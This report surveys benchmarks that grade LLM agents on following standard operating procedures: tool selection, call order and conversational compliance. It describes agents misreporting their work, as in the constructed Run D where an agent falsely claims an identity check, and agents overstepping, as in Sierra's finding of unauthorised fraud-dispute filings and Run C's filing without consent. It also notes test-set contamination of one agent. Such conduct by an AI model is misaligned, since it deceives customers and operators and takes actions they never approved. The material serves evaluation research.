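# Standard operating procedures as a test of LLM agents: tool-selection accuracy and conversational compliance

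## What a procedure asks of an agent and what a test can record

A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a written document that fixes the steps, order, conditions and exceptions for recurring work. Laboratories, drug companies and call centres use SOPs so that the work comes out the same way whoever does it. ICH, the international body that sets standards for clinical trials of medicines, calls this "uniformity of the performance of a specific activity". *Guidance for Preparing Standard Operating Procedures*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2001), advises writers to set out the steps in order, with enough detail that someone with limited experience of the work can do it unsupervised. It adds that inspectors often use SOPs as checklists when they audit, so the same document is used both to instruct the worker and to check the work.

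Since 2025, researchers have built several tests in which the worker is a language model. These models are agents, meaning they can call software tools and, in many of the tests, talk with a customer.

### How an agent works through a procedure

The model itself only produces text. At the start, its prompt usually contains the SOP, the request and a description of each available tool, such as a database search or a form submission. The model then writes either a message to the customer or a tool call, which names a software function to run and gives its arguments. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then chooses the step that the SOP prescribes for that result, and the process repeats until the conversation ends, which might happen after a failed identity check, for instance. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying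 evals for AI agents* points out that any score therefore measures the model and the surrounding software together.

A step in a procedure may take several tool calls or none. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a customer-support benchmark named JourneyBench, distinguishes tools from tasks. A tool performs a single operation, such as fetching a customer's record, and a task such as verifying identity may take several tools. An agent can also read out a notice, ask a question and wait for the answer without using any software, and then the only evidence that it did so is in the conversation.

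### Four records of a run

The simplest thing to record is the outcome of a run, either the agent's final answer or the final state of the database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential test of customer-service agents, compares the database at the end of each conversation with a goal state that annotators fixed in advance.

A test can also record which tools the agent called. Tool-selection accuracy is calculated from this record and measures how often the agent calls the tools the task requires and no wrong ones. A third record covers the order of the calls and their arguments, because an agent can pick the right tool but give it the wrong account number, or make all the right calls in the wrong order. JourneyBench scores the sequence of calls first, and checks the arguments only if the sequence is exactly right.

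The fourth record is the messages, meaning everything the agent and the customer said to each other.

The trace is the ordered record of a run's tool calls, tool results and, where the test keeps them, messages. Anthropic's definition also includes the model's reasoning. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of customer service in regulated industries, keeps messages, tool calls, results and customer confirmations in a single log, in the order they happened. A single log is useful because some requirements relate a message to a tool call, such as the requirement that the customer agree before the agent acts.

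### A constructed example: one dispute, four runs

The following example is constructed, though its notice comes from a real rule. A customer phones a bank to dispute a 240-dollar debit card purchase that the customer did not make. An agent takes the call and works from this SOP:

1. Verify the customer's identity (tool: `verify_identity`).
2. Look up the disputed transaction (tool: `get_transaction`).
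3. Read out the notice: the bank requires written confirmation of the dispute within 10 business days, and this is the address for it.
4. Ask whether to file the dispute, and obtain an explicit yes.
5. File the dispute (tool: `file_dispute`, with the transaction number, the amount and the reason).

Step 3 follows Regulation E, the US rules on electronic payments from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, a bank may require a customer who reports an error orally to confirm it in writing within 10 business days. If it does, it must state the requirement and give the address when the customer makes the report. The example uses a debit card because Regulation E covers debit card purchases, as *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) explains. For credit cards, by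 contrast, the CFPB's Regulation Z defines a billing error notice as a written one.

The notice can matter a good deal to the customer. A bank that needs more than 10 business days to investigate must normally credit the disputed money in the meantime, but it need not do so if it required written confirmation and none arrived in time. For a debit card purchase in a shop the investigation may last up to 90 days. A customer who never heard the notice could thus be without the 240 dollars for about three months, even though the dispute on file is perfectly correct. (Whether the bank could lawfully rely on a requirement it never mentioned is a separate question.)

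Suppose four runs all end with the same database record, which has the right customer, transaction and reason, and an amount of 240 dollars.

Run A follows all five steps.

In Run B, the agent verifies the customer's identity, reads the notice, gets the customer's agreement and files, but never looks up the transaction. Instead, it uses the transaction number the customer reads from a bank statement. The filing is correct because the customer happened to read the number correctly.

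In Run C, the agent makes all three tool calls in order and with the right arguments, then tells the customer that the dispute is on file. It gives no notice and never asks for consent.

In Run D, the agent opens by thanking the customer and saying that it has verified their identity, but it made no tool call to do so. Everything it does after that is correct, and the caller turns out to be the account holder.

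| Run | Fault | Final database state | Set of tools called | Order and arguments | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | No fault | No fault | No fault | No fault |
| B | No lookup | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Hidden |
| C | No notice, no consent | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
| D | False claim of an identity check | Hidden | Missing call visible, false claim hidden | Missing call visible, false claim hidden | Claim visible, but it reads as true |

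All four runs pass a check of the database. A check of the tool calls fails Runs B and D but passes Run C, because its calls are the same as Run A's. Run C fails only on conversational compliance. Process compliance is whether a run met the procedure's requirements on the way to its result, and conversational compliance is the part that concerns messages, which covers disclosures, questions, consent, permitted wording and their timing.

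In Run D, the tool calls show that the identity check is missing, but the messages alone look exemplary. A grader has to compare the two records to find the false statement. Anthropic gives a related case in which an agent says "Your flight has been booked" and success depends on whether the database holds a reservation. Checking the database would not reveal the problem in Run D, because the database there is correct.

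None of the four runs fails only because its steps are out of order, but such failures are easy to construct. An agent that files the dispute before looking up the transaction has still called exactly the right set of tools. In a subtler case, an agent makes the three calls in the right order but reads the notice and asks for consent only afterwards. Its tool calls are complete and its messages contain everything the SOP requires, so only a trace that records calls and messages in a single sequence shows that the consent came after the filing.

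The example closely resembles one from Yu and colleagues, in which two agents file identical disputes but only one gives the Regulation E notice. The regulation requires the notice when the customer reports the error. Because that is hard to pin to one moment in a conversation, CXBench instead checks that the agent gave the notice before asking the customer to confirm the draft dispute. Both this checkpoint and the customer's confirmation are the benchmark's own rules, not requirements of Regulation E. SOPs commonly mix legal duties with internal rules, so an agent can break a procedure without breaking the law.

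Designers can also have software carry out some steps instead of the agent. In CXBench's default mode, the agent has no filing tool. It prepares a draft, and the software files it once the customer has confirmed the details. In this mode, the missing consent in Run C could not lead to a filed dispute, but the agent could still leave out the notice, which was Run C's other fault.

### Verifiers, judges and simulated users

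A rule-based verifier is a program that checks a run against fixed conditions without a language model's judgment. For the dispute, it might require that `verify_identity` returned a success, that `get_transaction` came after it and before `file_dispute`, and that the transaction number was the same in the last two calls. Run B fails the second condition, Run D fails the first, and Run C passes all three. Anthropic lists speed, low cost and reproducibility as advantages of such graders, and gives their main weakness as brittleness when a valid answer departs from the expected pattern. This weakness is greatest when the verifier checks messages. A program that searches the conversation for "written confirmation" would fail an agent that asks for a signed letter, and would pass one that tells the customer no written confirmation is necessary. A verifier can check a conversational step more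 reliably if the software logs it as a separate event. CXBench logs the customer's confirmation of the draft this way, so a program can check that it came before the filing.

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another model's messages against written criteria. In CXBench, the judge receives the trace and a checklist for the task. For each requirement, it returns a pass or a fail, a severity, the number of the relevant event in the trace and the evidence for its finding. Failing any item, however minor, fails the judge's part of the grade. For Run C, the checklist would cover the written-confirmation requirement, the address and the explicit yes, and the judge could accept any wording that conveyed them. But according to Anthropic, model-based graders can give different verdicts on the same run, cost more than code and need calibration against human graders. If the judge reads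 only the conversation in Run D, it has no evidence against the agent's claim to have verified the customer's identity.

A simulated user is a language model that plays the customer in a test conversation. The test gives it a private brief, for instance the customer's name, the disputed purchase and what the customer wants, and it writes its replies during the conversation. In CXBench it sees the agent's messages and the draft for confirmation but none of the tool calls, which is roughly the position of a real caller, so it can't detect the false statement in Run D. When it approves the draft, it confirms only that the details match its brief, not that the agent followed the procedure. Balaji and colleagues found that their simulated users sometimes invented details that were not in the brief or ended the conversation before the procedure was complete. Either mistake can lower the score of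 an agent that did nothing wrong. A simulated user might also make an error that favors the agent. If it said "yes, go ahead" before the agent asked, it would be hard to tell whether the agent would have sought consent. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released τ³-bench, which extends the test to spoken conversations.

Two of the benchmarks that use SOPs have almost the same name, and CXBench lists them on adjacent lines in its comparison of earlier work. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) contains industrial procedures from Amazon and scores the agent's final output. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed SOPBench, comes from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and uses a rule-based verifier to check the agent's actions, their order and the resulting database. The rest of this report refers to the two as Amazon's SOP-Bench and UC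 Santa Barbara's SOPBench.

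## The case for scoring results and tool use

An airline that puts an agent on its customer line wants correct bookings, cancellations and refunds. A well-run conversation does not help a customer if the agent cancels the wrong reservation. The airline may not mind whether the agent looked up the customer's profile before or after the flight, as long as it cancels the right one. Programs can check results reproducibly and with little effort, which makes it easy to compare models and repeat the comparison later. Scoring results also does not penalize an agent for taking a valid route that the test's designers did not think of. Tool calls are nearly as easy to score, because software logs every one.

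### From single calls to whole conversations

Early tests scored tool use one request at a time. Gorilla and API-Bank, both from 2023, and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, from 2024, check whether a model writes the right function call for a request. Yao and colleagues objected that in the Berkeley leaderboard and similar tests of the time, the user's first instruction contained everything the model needed. Nandi and colleagues similarly objected that Gorilla and API-Bank test calls in isolation, with little surrounding procedure.

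τ-bench put the calls inside a conversation. The agent gets a written policy and a set of database tools, and a simulated user brings the request. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. If the rules allow only one of these, the customer will take whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. The correct result is a single change to the database, the return of the bottle. Besides leaving the right database, the agent must have included the strings "54.04" and "41.64" in its messages. So τ-bench does look at the messages, but only for required pieces of information.

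The agent may look things up in any order, and the customer may phrase the request in any way. To allow this, the designers had to ensure that each task has only one correct final database. They wrote a brief for the simulated user, ran an agent, read the transcript and tightened the brief until they saw no ambiguity left. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected those that agents rarely or never passed. Yao and colleagues describe this as accepting slow annotation in exchange for fast, objective grading. With GPT-4o as the agent, a retail conversation cost about 61 cents in 2024, including 23 cents for the simulated user. Comparing two databases adds practically nothing to that cost.

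### How much of the policy reaches the database

Yao and colleagues concede that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, an agent could pass even if it issued a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

They also ran the tasks without the policy in the agent's prompt, and the results suggest how large the gap between passing and following the policy might be. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 61.2% to 56.8% in retail and from 33.2% to 10.8% in the airline domain. The retail policy is close to common sense, so an agent that has never seen it does almost as well, and a pass there is weak evidence that the agent followed the policy. Airline rules about baggage and fare classes are more arbitrary, and an agent that doesn't know them usually leaves the wrong record.

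A result check therefore tests rule-following to the extent that breaking the rules changes the result, which designers can control. One task in Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a 2026 extension of the benchmark to banking, combines a disputed transaction with a request for a higher credit limit. The two policies interact, so an agent that skips a step or takes the steps in the wrong order leaves the database in the wrong state. The check can also catch some actions the customer didn't approve, because they leave records that should not be there. Sierra found that many models completed the expected actions and then took others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the task called only for a replacement card.

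A more practical problem is that the answer key can be wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, part of a Princeton University leaderboard for agents, reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as incorrect answer keys or contradictions in the policy. A program applies a faulty key as consistently as a correct one. The leaderboard now reports the remaining 26 tasks separately. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* records that the leaderboard also withdrew its results for one agent after finding examples from the test set in the agent's demonstration file. Explicit keys make such faults easier to correct. When Sierra released τ³-bench, it included fixes to the older domains from an Amazon audit and from outside contributors, including Anthropic.

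### Passing every time

A customer-service agent handles the same kind of request thousands of times, so its average success rate is only part of what a company needs to know. Yao and colleagues proposed a second measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that an agent passes all of k independent runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent passes c of n runs, the estimate for that task is:

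pass^k = (c choose k) / (n choose k)

Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. For an agent that passes 6 of 8 runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or about 0.54. Pass@k, the usual measure for code generation, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and for the same agent pass@2 is 27/28, or about 0.96. A programmer can run the tests and keep the attempt that works, but a customer gets only one attempt.

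The average alone does not determine pass^k. An agent that averages 61% has a pass^8 of 61% if it always passes the same 61% of tasks and always fails the rest, but only about 2% if it has a 61% chance of passing each task. GPT-4o averaged 61% on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%, so many of its passes were on tasks it could not pass reliably.

Measuring this takes many runs. Running every retail task eight times produces 920 conversations, which a program can grade in moments, much faster than a human reviewer could.

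### Where current models stand

Sierra's second version, τ²-bench, came out in June 2025, according to the website of Barres, one of the researchers behind the series. Its telecom tasks simulate technical support in which the customer has to take some of the actions. Sierra reports that leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first try.

The banking tasks in τ³-bench are harder. The agent has to find the relevant procedures among 698 documents, and a task takes 9.5 tool calls on average and up to 33. At the launch in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of tasks on the first try and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later raised these figures to 37.4% and 20.6%. By the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 51.3%, and Grok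 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 were less than a point behind. The firm runs the test itself, so its scores may not be strictly comparable with Sierra's, but the improvement is clear.

Search is only part of the difficulty. Even when Sierra gave agents the exact documents they needed, the best score at launch was only about 40%. Spoken conversations are harder than text, but the gap is closing. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best voice agent improved from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for text models that reason before they answer.

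Newer tests also score results more strictly. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the banking tasks in its general index with AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 business workflows. An agent earns partial credit for each objective it completes, but any guardrail violation reduces its score for that workflow to zero. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5%, but it completed every objective without a violation on only 41.6% of the workflows. Claude Fable 5.1 did so on 32.1%.

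### How Amazon's SOP-Bench works

Amazon's SOP-Bench has longer procedures than most of these tests but doesn't involve conversation. It contains 2,411 tasks across 12 business domains and 13 procedures. Two of the procedures are easier and harder versions of the same fraud investigation.

Nandi and colleagues built each procedure in stages. A domain expert wrote a first version of the SOP and listed the steps it had to cover. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 then drafted a data schema, revised the SOP to fit it, and generated the task data, the tool descriptions and the code for the tools. Experts checked the output of each stage. The researchers also deliberately complicated some procedures with features such as irrelevant detail, ambiguous thresholds or tools that nearly duplicate one another.

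It is unclear how much of the text the experts wrote. All ten procedures in the June 2025 version of the benchmark reappear in the August 2026 version, with the same lengths and the same numbers of tasks and tools. In 2025, Nandi and colleagues called these procedures synthetic and stated in a disclaimer that language models had generated them and that they did not represent those of any real organization. Experts certainly helped check them, but the wording may not be what a hospital or a warehouse actually uses.

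In the patient intake procedure, for example, the agent receives a new patient's record and has to validate the insurance and prescription cover, assess the patient's risk, check the pharmacy and decide whether the registration succeeds. Part of the risk assessment is simple arithmetic. A former smoker (1 point) who drinks heavily (3 points) and doesn't exercise (2 points) gets a lifestyle score of 6. The agent must return six fields and the final decision.

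The tools return prerecorded outputs instead of connecting to real systems. The dataset stores the inputs and outputs of each tool call for every task, so every agent gets the same output from the same call, and nobody has to maintain a live insurance database for the test.

None of the 13 procedures includes a live customer. Nandi and colleagues specify that the one labelled customer service runs "without real-time customer interaction". The agent gets an account ID and a description of the problem, diagnoses the fault from system data and writes a structured summary. The email procedure classifies messages that sellers have already sent, and patient intake starts from a completed record. In the 2025 version, if one of the two agents asked a non-critical clarifying question, the software answered it automatically. The benchmark can therefore test whether an agent reaches the right decision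 about a customer, but not what it would say to one.

### Two agents and three rates

Nandi and colleagues tested two agent designs. The function-calling agent uses the model's built-in ability to call tools, for up to 10 rounds. The ReAct agent writes a thought before each tool call and reads the result before writing the next thought, for up to 15 rounds. It must run at least one tool before answering.

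The paper defines three rates, where n is the number of tasks, n_c the number that the agent marks as complete and n_a the number that it completes correctly:

- Execution completion rate: ECR = n_c / n
- Conditional task success rate: C-TSR = n_a / n_c
- Task success rate: TSR = n_a / n

TSR is thus the product of the other two. Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks, marks 180 as complete and gets 126 of those right. Its ECR is 90%, its C-TSR is 70% and its TSR is 63%. Another agent that marks all 200 as complete and also gets 126 right has the same TSR, but it submits 74 wrong answers instead of 54. A company that passes unfinished cases to its staff would prefer the agent that left 20 unfinished.

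In the 2025 results, the ReAct agent finished only 60% of the tasks in the email procedure but got essentially all of those right. On business verification, the function-calling agent finished every task but got only 19% right. In the newer results, Claude 4 Opus finishes at least 99% of the tasks in every procedure, so its C-TSR and TSR are almost the same and ECR adds little information.

### Results by procedure and by model

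For each procedure, the table shows the highest TSR of any model-agent combination in the August 2026 version. It also shows the TSR of Claude 4 Opus with the ReAct agent, the combination with the highest average TSR.

| Procedure | Tasks | Tools | Best TSR | Best combination | Claude 4 Opus, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient intake | 90 | 6 | 100% | Several | 100% |
| Aircraft inspection | 150 | 7 | 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ReAct | 97% |
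| Email intent | 122 | 4 | 99% | Claude 4 Sonnet, ReAct | 98% |
| Referral abuse, easier | 200 | 3 | 98% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, ReAct | 97% |
| Referral abuse, harder | 200 | 6 | 98% | Claude 4 Opus, function calling | 96% |
| Video classification | 198 | 25 | 95% | Claude 4 Sonnet, either agent | 94% |
| Dangerous goods | 327 | 5 | 87% | Claude 4 Sonnet, function calling | 83% |
| Traffic spoofing | 200 | 6 | 86% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, function calling | 60% |
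| Customer service | 208 | 10 | 79% | Llama 3.3 70B, ReAct | 56% |
| Warehouse inspection | 200 | 12 | 69% | Claude 4.1 Opus, ReAct | 65% |
| Content flagging | 226 | 4 | 60% | DeepSeek-R1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, ReAct | 27% |
| Video annotation | 168 | 26 | 58% | GPT-OSS 120B, ReAct | 38% |
| Business verification | 122 | 8 | 58% | Claude 4.5 Opus, ReAct | 31% |

The number of tools doesn't explain why some procedures are harder than others. Content flagging has only four tools and is one of the hardest, while several models score about 95% on video classification, which has 25. More complex rules lower some models' scores. DeepSeek-R1 falls from 52.5% on the easier version of the referral abuse procedure to 6% on the harder one. Claude 4 Opus does about equally well on both, though it takes longer on the harder one.

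The averages by model are as follows, in order of release:

| Model | Released | ReAct | Function calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | October 2024 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 56.5% | Not run |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 55.7% | Not run |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 51.8% | 62.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | May 2025 | 68.7% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus | May 2025 | 72.4% | 68.2% |
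| GPT-OSS 120B | August 2025 | 48.4% | Not run |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | August 2025 | 69.4% | 66.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | September 2025 | 63.3% | 67.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | October 2025 | 52.2% | 62.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | November 2025 | 68.3% | 66.7% |

The newest model tested is about a year old, and the paper has no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis lists dozens of evaluations, but not Amazon's SOP-Bench. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what the best agents can do with these procedures today.

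Nandi and colleagues conclude that a newer model is not necessarily better, and they advise companies to test an upgrade before they deploy it. The advice is sensible, but one or two procedures can account for most of the difference between two average scores. With the ReAct agent, Claude 4.5 Opus trails Claude 4 Opus by about four points. Almost all of that gap comes from traffic spoofing, where the newer model scored 12% and the older one 60%. Without that procedure, the averages are 72.9% and 73.4%. The ReAct agent's four-point lead over function calling for Claude 4 Opus comes almost entirely from aircraft inspection (97% against 45%). Four of the ReAct averages also leave out one or two procedures that have no score. For a company choosing a model, the score on the procedure closest to its own work is more useful than the average.

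The surrounding software and data seem to matter at least as much as the model. In June 2025, Nandi and colleagues reported average success rates of 27% for function calling and 48% for ReAct, both with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. In the 2026 version, the same model scores about 65% with either agent. That version has three more procedures, so the averages are not directly comparable, but scores also rose within single procedures. On patient intake, the function-calling agent went from 0% to 95.5% with the same model. The models' function-calling averages in the 2026 version are all within six points of each other.

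### Tool choice among distractors

Amazon's SOP-Bench includes an experiment on large sets of tools. Nandi and colleagues ran the video annotation procedure with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the ReAct agent, first with only the 6 relevant tools and then with 20 distractors added. The distractors lowered the success rate from 37% to 20.8%. If both conditions covered all 168 tasks, that is about 62 correct answers against 35, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But the experiment covers only one model, one agent design and one procedure, and 63% of the tasks failed even without distractors.

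The experiment measures tool selection only through final success. Wrong tool choices are the obvious explanation for the drop, but the agent might also have spent too many of its 15 rounds on distractors before choosing the right tools, or handled the task worse because 20 more tool descriptions made the prompt longer. Results from other models make the score even harder to interpret. With all 26 tools available, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 scored 46.9% and GPT-OSS 120B scored 58.4%, both better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only the 6 it needed. GPT-OSS 120B took about three seconds per task, and we can't tell from its success rate whether it chose its tools well or barely used them. Nandi and colleagues leave direct measures of tool choice and tool-calling accuracy to future work.

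The June 2025 version did include some direct counts. Its abstract states that when the set of tools is much larger than necessary, agents call an incorrect tool "nearly 100% of the time". This is the share of runs with at least one incorrect tool call, not the share of calls that were incorrect. In the video classification procedure, which needed 5 of the 25 available tools, the function-calling agent called at least one unwanted tool in every run. Nandi and colleagues also found that 74.8% of the agent's calls in this procedure failed, and that incorrect arguments caused about half of the failures.

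On video classification, the agent gave the right final answer in 52% of tasks, even though every run included a wrong tool. On content flagging, which has only four tools, it called all the required ones in 66.9% of tasks but completed none of the tasks successfully. Arguments were again a large part of the problem, since 79.3% of the calls failed and most of those failures involved parameters. A test that reported only success rates would rank content flagging far below video classification and would not show that the agent's choice of tools was, if anything, better on content flagging.

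## The case for scoring the order of tool calls

An agent can call every tool a task requires and still break the procedure, because many steps are useful only if they come before another step. For example, a bank can't use a credit check to decide whether to make a loan it has already paid out. On this view, a procedure exists largely to put certain checks before certain actions, so a test of whether an agent follows it has to score the order of its tool calls.

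A correct result is weak evidence that an agent followed the procedure, because most cases are ordinary. Suppose 2 in every 100 callers to a bank are impostors, and an agent never verifies anyone's identity. It still leaves the right record after 98 of 100 calls, and it would get full marks on a test with no impostors. Balaji and colleagues give the example of an agent that approves a loan without doing the risk assessment. The customer is satisfied and the loan may be sound, but the bank has taken on a risk it never measured.

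Scoring the order of calls is also practical. A rule-based verifier can check the sequence as well as the result, so Li and colleagues don't need human graders or LLM judges. A program can also grade the order of calls in runs that another benchmark has already recorded. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, do this for τ²-bench using tool names, arguments and call order, but their program cannot check free-form speech.

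### How UC Santa Barbara's SOPBench encodes a procedure

The first version of UC Santa Barbara's SOPBench, which appeared in March 2025 under the name AgentOrca, has 663 tasks in five domains: a bank, a department of motor vehicles (DMV), a library, a health insurer and an online market. It divides the agent's tools into two kinds. A service action does what the customer asked for, such as transferring money or renewing a registration. A verification action checks a fact the agent needs first, such as whether the customer has logged in or how much money is in the account.

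Each service action has a rule that combines one or more constraints, 2.65 on average, and a table lists the verification actions that can establish each constraint. Constraints combine in four ways, which Li and colleagues illustrate with the DMV. A *single* rule has one constraint, such as verifying that a vehicle has valid insurance before renewing its registration. Under an *and* rule, every constraint must hold, so an applicant for a driving test must be old enough and must have passed the knowledge test. Under an *or* rule, one is enough, so a customer can prove their identity with either a password or a social security number. A *chain* also fixes the order of the checks. To renew vehicle insurance, the agent first verifies that the customer has a registered vehicle, then that the vehicle is currently insured. Designers can nest these four types to build longer rules.

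The benchmark expresses every rule in both English and code. The agent reads the English version in its prompt, and the software doesn't stop it from breaking the rule. A second system runs alongside the agent with the same tools and starting database, but its code enforces the rule before any action goes through. Li and colleagues use this second system as the answer key.

A run has to pass three checks:

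1. Every service action that the agent took was permitted at the moment the agent took it.
2. The agent's final database matches the one that the rule-enforcing program produced.
3. The agent made all the required verifications before the service action.

For the third check, the program turns the rule into a graph. The nodes are actions, and an edge runs between a service action and each verification it depends on. The program then compares the agent's calls with the graph. Li and colleagues added this check because an agent might reach the right decision by guessing.

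### A driving-test booking

The DMV's `schedule_test` tool books both knowledge tests and driving tests. For a driving test, its rule comes down to five conditions:

| Condition | Verification action |
|---|---|
| The applicant has logged in | `login_user` |
| The requested slot is free | `internal_test_slot_avail` |
| The applicant has passed the knowledge test and has no driving test scheduled | `internal_get_test_details` |
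| The applicant has reached the minimum age | `internal_get_interaction_time` and `internal_get_user_birthday` |
| The applicant has attempts left | `internal_get_test_details` |

The agent needs only five verification calls because `internal_get_test_details` covers two of the conditions. None of the five has a prerequisite, so the agent may make them in any of 120 orders, as long as all five come before `schedule_test`.

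Suppose the minimum age is 16, and a 17-year-old who meets every condition asks for a free slot. An agent passes all three checks if it makes the five calls and then books the test.

A second agent books the test without looking up the applicant's birthday, perhaps because most people who ask for a test are old enough. The applicant is 17, so the booking is permitted and the database is correct, and only the third check fails. Run B in the bank dispute had the same kind of fault, because the agent filed the right transaction number without looking it up.

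If the applicant is 15, the program blocks the booking and leaves the database unchanged. An agent that makes all five calls in a valid order and then books the test therefore passes the third check but fails the other two. An agent that wrongly turns away the 17-year-old also fails, because its database lacks an appointment that the program's database contains.

The graph can show that an agent looked up the birthday, but not that it used the result. An agent that fetches every record and then always books would pass with the 17-year-old. Li and colleagues mostly solve this by varying which constraints hold across tasks, so an agent that ignores the records will eventually book a test for a 15-year-old and fail. GPT-4o writes a customer request and a starting database for each combination of constraints, at about 1.4 cents per task. A program checks the format, and the researchers run each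 case to confirm the expected outcome.

This method probably also explains why refusals can outnumber permitted requests. If an action requires three conditions to all be met, only one of the eight possible combinations permits it. The overall pass rate may therefore depend more on how well an agent refuses requests than on how well it carries out permitted ones.

### What the first results showed

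Li and colleagues ran seven function-calling models on all 663 tasks. GPT-4o passed 69.1%, and the other six each passed fewer than half. Because of the cost, Li and colleagues tested three reasoning models on only the 130 healthcare tasks, where o1 passed 91.5%, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 83.1% and DeepSeek-R1 54.7%.

The models rarely made errors in the tool calls. The most common failure was violating the required routine, followed by misjudging whether the action was allowed, and then by a mismatched database. This is fairly good evidence for checking the routine as well as the result. It is weaker evidence for checking the order, because the count does not separate late verifications from missing ones, and a measure of tool selection that ignored order would also catch the missing ones.

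Finding the relevant rules is part of the difficulty. The agent normally sees all the tools and rules for its domain. When Li and colleagues gave it only the requested action and the verifications for it, GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 69.1% to 78.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 49.2% to 73.3%. Persuasion by the user lowers pass rates.

The June 2025 version of the benchmark, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *SOPBench*, has 167 tools, more than 900 test cases and seven domains, including two new ones, a hotel and a university. Of the 18 models tested, reasoning models such as o4-mini-high still led, while other strong models passed 30% to 50% of the test cases. Scores from the two versions are not comparable because the tasks differ, and the models tested in both are now well over a year old.

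The later version came with more than 24,000 recorded runs, so other researchers can change a rule and grade them all again.

### The same procedure as text and as a program

The grading code contains an exact version of each procedure, but the agent gets a prose version. In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked what happens if the agent gets something closer to the code. They wrote a compiler that translates the benchmark's machine-readable rules into pseudo-code for all 830 tasks in the release they used.

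For a credit card application, the compiled procedure requires the model to collect the username, assets and income, and to run a subroutine that checks whether the username exists. The model must refuse if the username doesn't exist, and may submit the application only if all the checks pass. Each subroutine specifies which tool to use and must return a verdict and an excerpt from the tool's output.

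The study compared three ways of giving the model this material. In the first, the model had the benchmark's official text in its prompt throughout. In the second, it had the full compiled text. In the third, the software showed only the part of the program that the model was executing, about 570 characters instead of roughly 10,000. The model reported its progress through a bookkeeping tool, and the software recorded departures from the program but did not block them.

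The table shows pass rates on 125 Bank tasks, as judged by the benchmark's own evaluator:

| Model | Official text | Compiled text | Compiled, one part at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6% | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

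Compiling the text significantly helped two of the models and hurt none. Showing it in parts helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash and badly hurt the two weakest models. Across all seven domains, switching from the second method to the third raised the scores of the two strong models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 88.2% to 92.9% and Qwen3.7-Plus from 85.7% to 91.1%. On the Bank tasks, the third method also roughly doubled the amount of text that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to read.

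Nearly all of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's improvement on the Bank tasks came from refusals. It correctly declined 68.6% of the forbidden requests with the official text, 93.0% with the compiled text and all of them with the third method. Its accuracy on permitted requests changed little, at 74.4%, 71.8% and 76.9% respectively. Because 86 of the 125 tasks call for a refusal, the third method's overall score of 92.8% somewhat overstates the agent's performance. It still failed 9 of the 39 permitted requests.

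A low score therefore need not mean that a model can't follow procedures, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 22 points on the same tasks from a change in how it received them. (*One Step at a Time* (2026) applies step-by-step delivery to Amazon's SOP-Bench.)

As in τ-bench, some tasks are faulty. Yu, Yin and colleagues confirmed two defects in the bank's software. The tool for canceling a credit card looks for the card number in the wrong place, so it always fails. The tool for paying a bill by credit card reports success without adding the amount to the card's balance, so the final database can never match the key. The researchers left out nine Bank tasks before comparing the methods, some because of these defects and others because no agent had passed them in the runs they consulted. Counting all nine as failures would lower DeepSeek-V4-Flash's three scores to 65.7%, 80.6% and 86.6% but would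 not change the order of the methods.

### How JourneyBench turns a graph into a conversation

JourneyBench, from the customer-support software company Observe.AI, starts from the path that an agent should take through a conversation. It represents each procedure as an SOP graph without loops, in which nodes are tasks and edges are permitted transitions. Each node contains a task description, the tools for the task and the conditions for moving on. In the loan procedure, the risk assessment node leads to one node if the tool returns acceptable risk and to another if it returns high risk.

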